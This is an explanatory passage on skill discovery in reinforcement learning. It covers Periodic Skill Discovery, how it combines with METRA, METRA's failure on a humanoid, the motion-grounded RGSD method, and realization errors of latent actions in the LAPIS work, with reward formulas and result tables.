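Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, replace the straight rays with circles. (Their first author is Jonghae Park, whereas METRA's is Seohong Park.) In their method, PSD, the policy π(a|s,L) receives a whole number L instead of a direction and should repeat its movement every 2L steps. The encoder also receives L and learns to map the states onto a circle of diameter L. Half a period takes L steps, so states L steps apart belong at opposite points. The encoder's training maximises the average of

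‖φ_L(sₜ₊L) − φ_L(sₜ)‖ − k‖φ_L(sₜ₊L) + φ_L(sₜ)‖.

The first term pushes the two states apart, up to a distance of L. The second, with k set to 0.5, centres the circle on the origin, because opposite points on such a circle sum to zero. Consecutive states can be at most L·sin(π/2L) apart, which is the side length of a regular polygon with 2L corners. Park, Cho and colleagues prove that the best encoder places the states at the corners of this polygon.

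With L = 20, the polygon has 40 corners about 1.57 units apart, and the Ant should complete a cycle in 40 steps, or two seconds. With L = 5, the polygon has ten corners about 1.55 units apart. The latent step is nearly the same length in both cases, so a longer period means a larger circle, not slower movement around it.

The policy's reward at each step is exp(−10Δ²), where Δ is the difference between the length of the actual latent step and the side of the polygon. A step of the right length gets a reward of 1, and one that is 0.3 too short gets 0.41. Since the reward depends on length and not direction, the second half of the cycle doesn't cancel the first. With L = 20, the total reward for a full cycle can reach 40.

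With a fixed encoder, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring corners would earn as much reward as going round the circle. Rollouts are therefore needed to check whether training the encoder and policy together produces the intended cycles. In one test on the Ant with L = 20, the joints completed about five cycles in 200 steps, consistent with a period of 40. In a separate check, the latent distances in 1,000 stored transitions were close to their theoretical values. The joint angles are better evidence about behaviour than these distances because they do not come from the encoder.

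Park, Cho and colleagues also compared the rhythms of PSD's skills with those of DIAYN, DADS, CSD and METRA. They ran 16 skills from each method and broke each trajectory down into its main frequencies. As expected, since only PSD trains for variety in period, its skills covered a wide range of frequencies, while those of METRA and CSD were concentrated in narrow bands.

A fairer test of usefulness is whether a second controller can solve new tasks by choosing among the finished skills. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. In the hurdle tasks, the robot earned a reward for each unevenly spaced hurdle it cleared. In the friction tasks, the grip of its feet changed every 100 steps.

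| Task | PSD | METRA | Best of DIAYN, DADS and CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 3.8 ± 2.0 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |
| Two-legged walker, hurdles | 5.4 ± 1.4 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 4.1 ± 1.3 |
| Half-cheetah, friction | 43.4 ± 19.1 | 30.1 ± 13.1 | 13.2 ± 3.4 |
| Two-legged walker, friction | 8.7 ± 1.7 | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 5.3 ± 0.3 |

PSD had the highest average on all four tasks, although the results varied widely between seeds. All five methods also received a reward for forward speed during training, so these skills were not learned entirely without supervision.

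PSD's latent space is also hard to draw. Training with two dimensions was unstable for complex robots such as the Ant and the humanoid, so the researchers used three or six and drew the circles in two dimensions with PCA. They suspect the extra dimensions help because circles for different periods can lie in different planes. A circle tilted 60 degrees from the page looks like an ellipse half as wide as it is long, so a circle's size in the drawing may not match its period.

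The agent trained on only four values of L at a time, spread over the current range. At values in between, its movement repeated only approximately every 2L steps. When the half-cheetah learned from camera images, its periods were shorter and less varied than when it received its state as numbers. Park, Cho and colleagues suspect that the images made vertical movement hard to see, in which case the encoder would have had too little information to represent it well.

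The period also leaves the two gaits unresolved, because a trot and a three-legged hop can both repeat every 40 steps.

### Combining direction and period

An Ant could run east with quick, short strides or with slow, long ones, so a policy needs separate inputs for direction and period. Park, Cho and colleagues first tried to combine METRA and PSD by training their encoders separately and adding their rewards. All the skills collapsed into a single behaviour with a short period. Quick movements usually change the latent position more per step, so METRA's reward favoured the shortest period regardless of L.

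Combining METRA and PSD worked once each encoder also received the other method's variable. METRA's encoder became φ(s, L) and PSD's became φ_L(s, z). This probably helps because METRA can learn a different map for each period, so even a slow gait can move one full unit per step in its own map. Floor tracks and frequency spectra of the Ant's rollouts show that z then controlled the direction and L the rhythm.

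If the remedy gives each period L its own map, latent lengths in METRA's plot are comparable only between rollouts with the same L. Suppose a quick gait covers twice as much floor per step as a slow one, but both move one latent unit per step. Their rays would be equally long, although one Ant ran twice as far. Colouring the rays by z alone would also hide the difference in rhythm.

### METRA on a humanoid

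*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* tested METRA on a simulated humanoid with 359-dimensional observations and 69-dimensional actions. The arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and arbitrarily, and the paper concludes that none of the skills was meaningful. It attributes this to the humanoid's many joints, because the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, but only a small share of those movements would be recognisable to a person.

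The lack of the humanoid's floor position in the observations may be another cause. The observations listed in the paper include the height of the pelvis and the rotation and velocity of the joints, but not the humanoid's location. If METRA received these observations, a steady walk earned no reward, and the same failure would be likely in a body with fewer joints. METRA did learn to make another humanoid run from camera images, where a colour gradient on the floor showed its position. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of many joints from that of missing coordinates.

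The paper argues that adding the coordinates would create a different problem, because METRA would earn most of its reward by moving in different directions, whatever the rest of the body did. This would happen because position can keep growing, while joint angles have limits. A position-only encoder omits far more in a humanoid than in the Ant, since some movements, such as shaking hands, do not change the body's position.

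The researchers also tried adding a time variable to the state of a METRA variant that learned its latent space from recorded motions. Ideally, each motion then lies along its own straight ray, with the state at step t placed t units from the centre. The pose at the start of a walk and the same pose a stride later map to different points, so the walk earns a reward again.

This arrangement fails when the agent switches from one motion to another, because METRA allows a step of at most one unit. Suppose two motions lie on rays at right angles, and the humanoid's pose resembles the first motion at step 100 and the second at step 101. The two points are √(100² + 101²), or about 142, units apart. The same switch between steps 1 and 2 would cover only about 2.2 units, so the conflict is greater the later the switch happens.

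A plot of the agent's path showed abrupt jumps of this kind, and the paper reports highly unstable training. A viewer could mistake such a jump for a sudden, violent movement, even if the humanoid's pose changed only slightly.

### Grounding the space in recorded motions

The paper's own method, RGSD, builds on DIAYN instead of METRA. It arranges the latent space before the agent starts to explore:

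1. An encoder learns from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. It maps each moment of a recording to a vector of 16 numbers with length one. Training pulls moments from the same recording together and pushes different recordings apart.
2. The average vector for a recording becomes its skill vector, z_m.
3. In 70 per cent of the training environments, the policy receives one of these vectors. Its reward rises with the inner product of z_m and the encoded state, and the episode ends if the body strays too far from the recording.
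4. In the other 30 per cent, the policy receives a random direction. A copy of the encoder keeps learning, as DIAYN's discriminator does, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original on the recorded behaviour.

In RGSD, a state's reward depends on its position on the sphere, not on its displacement since the last time step, so a walk can earn a high reward at every time step however often it repeats. The drawback is that the encoder maps a whole recording to almost exactly one point, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99998 between single moments and their recording's skill vector. A plot of this space can therefore show which recording a state resembles, but not which part of the stride the humanoid is in.

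The humanoid reproduced the recordings closely. On four of the five kinds of motion, it kept its body parts nearer to their recorded positions than Meta-Motivo did, a rival method that learns skills by imitation. But Meta-Motivo's movements scored as more natural on four of the five in a statistical comparison with the recordings.

RGSD also produced variations on its recordings. The humanoid learned to turn by different amounts while sidestepping and moving backwards, though the recordings of those styles contained no turns, and it punched at targets absent from the recordings. The researchers drew skill vectors from a small region around each z_m to obtain these variations. A wider region gave more varied movement that still resembled the original. This is good evidence that nearby vectors select similar behaviour, at least close to a recording.

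In a further test, a second controller had to reach goals while keeping to a commanded style. When the style was "backward" and the goal was in front, RGSD's humanoid took a long detour to keep moving backwards. Meta-Motivo's humanoid walked forwards. With a third method, CALM, the humanoid eventually ignored the style and ran forwards to every goal.

These results provide less evidence about the latent space between two recordings. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* leaves blends such as walking while punching to future work, so a viewer has no basis for interpreting the midpoint between a walk and a punch as a mixture of both. The approach also requires recordings of the kinds of movement that the agent should learn.

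### Latent actions that a robot cannot carry out

A point in a latent space can also represent an outcome that the robot cannot produce from its current state. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with latent actions, which are vectors that a network infers from video. An inverse model I(s,s′) compares the observations before and after a movement and returns a vector z that describes the change. A forward model has to predict s′ from s and z, so z must contain the relevant information. Neither model needs the motor commands. A decoder, trained on a few examples with known commands, later converts z into an action.

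Suppose a robot arm lifts a cube, and the inverse model encodes the change as z. If the gripper is open and 20 cm from the cube, no command can lift the cube within the next few steps, so z has no realization there. Ki and colleagues define the realization error of z in state s as

δ(s,z) = inf ‖I(s,s′) − z‖,

where the infimum, in effect the smallest value, is taken over all states s′ that the robot can reach from s with one action. An error of zero means that the robot can produce the change, or come arbitrarily close to it.

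Nobody can try every possible action, so Ki and colleagues searched a finite number of short action sequences. Some came from the recorded data, and an optimiser generated others by repeatedly sampling around the best found so far. If the search misses a solution, the measured error is too high. The following diagnostics all come from one simulated task, in which a robot arm moves a single cube.

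### Moving a latent to another state

Ki and colleagues took latents that the robot could realize in one state and searched for ways to realize them in other states. In 73 per cent of these transfers, the error exceeded their threshold of about 3.14 in the encoder's units.

The 73 per cent probably includes some latents that the robot can realize, because of where the threshold lies. It is halfway between the 90th percentile of the errors for latents in their original states, when the search had to find a solution without help, and the 10th percentile of the errors for latents in different states. If 27 per cent of the transferred latents fall below the threshold, so does their 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile for the original states must then lie above it. Assuming that the samples are similar, the unaided search would therefore wrongly reject at least 10 per cent of the latents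 that the robot can realize.

A larger search, with four times as many candidates per round and 12 rounds instead of five, reduced the reported error for transferred latents from 4.12 to 3.51. The error was still above the threshold, but the gap had shrunk by about three fifths. This supports Ki and colleagues' caution that a failed search does not prove that no realization exists. The result is good evidence that whether a latent can be realized depends on the state, but it gives only a weak estimate of how often transfers fail.

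### Gaps between realizable latents

The second diagnostic kept the state fixed. Ki and colleagues chose pairs of latents that the robot could realize from the same state and mixed them in different proportions. The errors for the mixtures exceeded the threshold, even though the search could reuse the action sequences for both original latents. The reported error was 4.02 with the normal search and 3.69 with the larger one.

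A possible reason is that contact changes abruptly. The gripper may be able to push the cube or pass beside it, but the average of the two changes might describe a cube that moves halfway without being touched. This differs from the smooth changes that the QDOS paper describes in an Ant maze. Whether a mixture works therefore depends on the environment and on which two vectors are mixed, and can't be determined from a straight line between two dots.

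These gaps can mislead a policy that searches for high-value latents. Ki and colleagues measured this with a round-trip test, in which they decoded a latent into an action, ran it, encoded the resulting change and compared the encoding with the original latent. As they gradually made a standard method optimize estimated value more aggressively in an ant maze, the round-trip error rose and the robot's success rate collapsed.

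The proposed remedy, LAPIS, learns only from state-latent pairs that occur in the data. It keeps the pairs with a high estimated value and trains a policy that can represent several separate groups of latents. With known commands for 5 per cent of the data, it succeeded in 62 per cent of trials on the single-cube task. A version that maximised estimated value directly succeeded in 5 per cent. Another version kept the filter but returned only one latent for each state, which can fall into the gap between two groups, and it succeeded in 36 per cent.

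However, staying close to the data can lower the success rate. In a medium-sized ant maze, LAPIS succeeded in 49 per cent of trials, while an older method, HIQL, succeeded in 89 per cent.

### Several actions with one outcome

The third diagnostic tested for merging. Ki and colleagues took 12 starting states, with eight target outcomes each, and searched for clearly different action sequences that led to almost the same outcome. They found at least two for 95 per cent of the targets. They compared outcomes by the positions in the simulator, so the sequences differed mainly in how the robot got there. A latent that encodes only the outcome gives all the sequences for a target the same vector.

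This is the two-gaits problem on a shorter timescale, and it can affect which policy is best. Suppose two actions lead to the same state, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. Both appear equally often in the data and share a latent, so the decoder picks each one half the time and the robot earns 0.5 on average. A policy that could choose between the actions would earn 1. For the Ant, the better-rewarded action might reach the same position with less torque.

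Ki and colleagues prove that a latent policy earns the same return in the latent model as in the real environment under four conditions:

1. The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
2. The policy chooses only latents that occur in the data for its current state.
3. Each combination of state and latent identifies a single next state.
4. The decoder chooses among actions that led from the current state to that next state in the data.

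In the example with two actions, all four conditions can hold, because the latent model also predicts a return of 0.5. For the best latent policy to be the best policy that keeps to the recorded actions, the reward must also depend only on the states before and after each action. Gymnasium's default reward for the Ant violates this because it penalises torque.

The fourth condition is hard to meet in practice because the decoder has to use the current state. On the cube task, when 5 per cent of the data had known commands, a decoder that ignored the state succeeded more often than one that used it (62 per cent against 55). When all the data had known commands, the decoder that used the state succeeded more often (74 per cent against 54).

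### From latent actions to skill vectors

A latent action describes a change that occurred in a recording, over three steps in these experiments, whereas a skill vector is a command the policy was trained with, usually for whole episodes. The policy always outputs actions in response to a skill vector, so calling one unrealizable means only that the robot cannot move as the latent space implies. For example, an Ant with a wall to its east still moves its legs under z = (1, 0), but its encoded position may not change.

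The dependence on state probably generalises best to other settings. The GenDa experiments independently showed it, with the same skill vector producing a different path from a new starting point. Merging also generalises, because it results from what an encoder leaves out. The finding about mixtures applies less to METRA's Ant, which practises directions from all round the circle during training. It is more relevant to methods that derive skill vectors from recordings, where a mixture may lie far from anything the agent has practised. The percentages apply only to the cube task and its encoder.

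Researchers could easily adapt the round-trip test by placing the Ant in many states, running one skill for 25 steps from each, and comparing the encoded displacement with the commanded direction. Marking the errors on a floor plan would show where the plotted rays no longer apply, such as beside walls or on slopes. However, the test relies on φ, so an Ant that moved in the right direction while dragging a leg would still pass.
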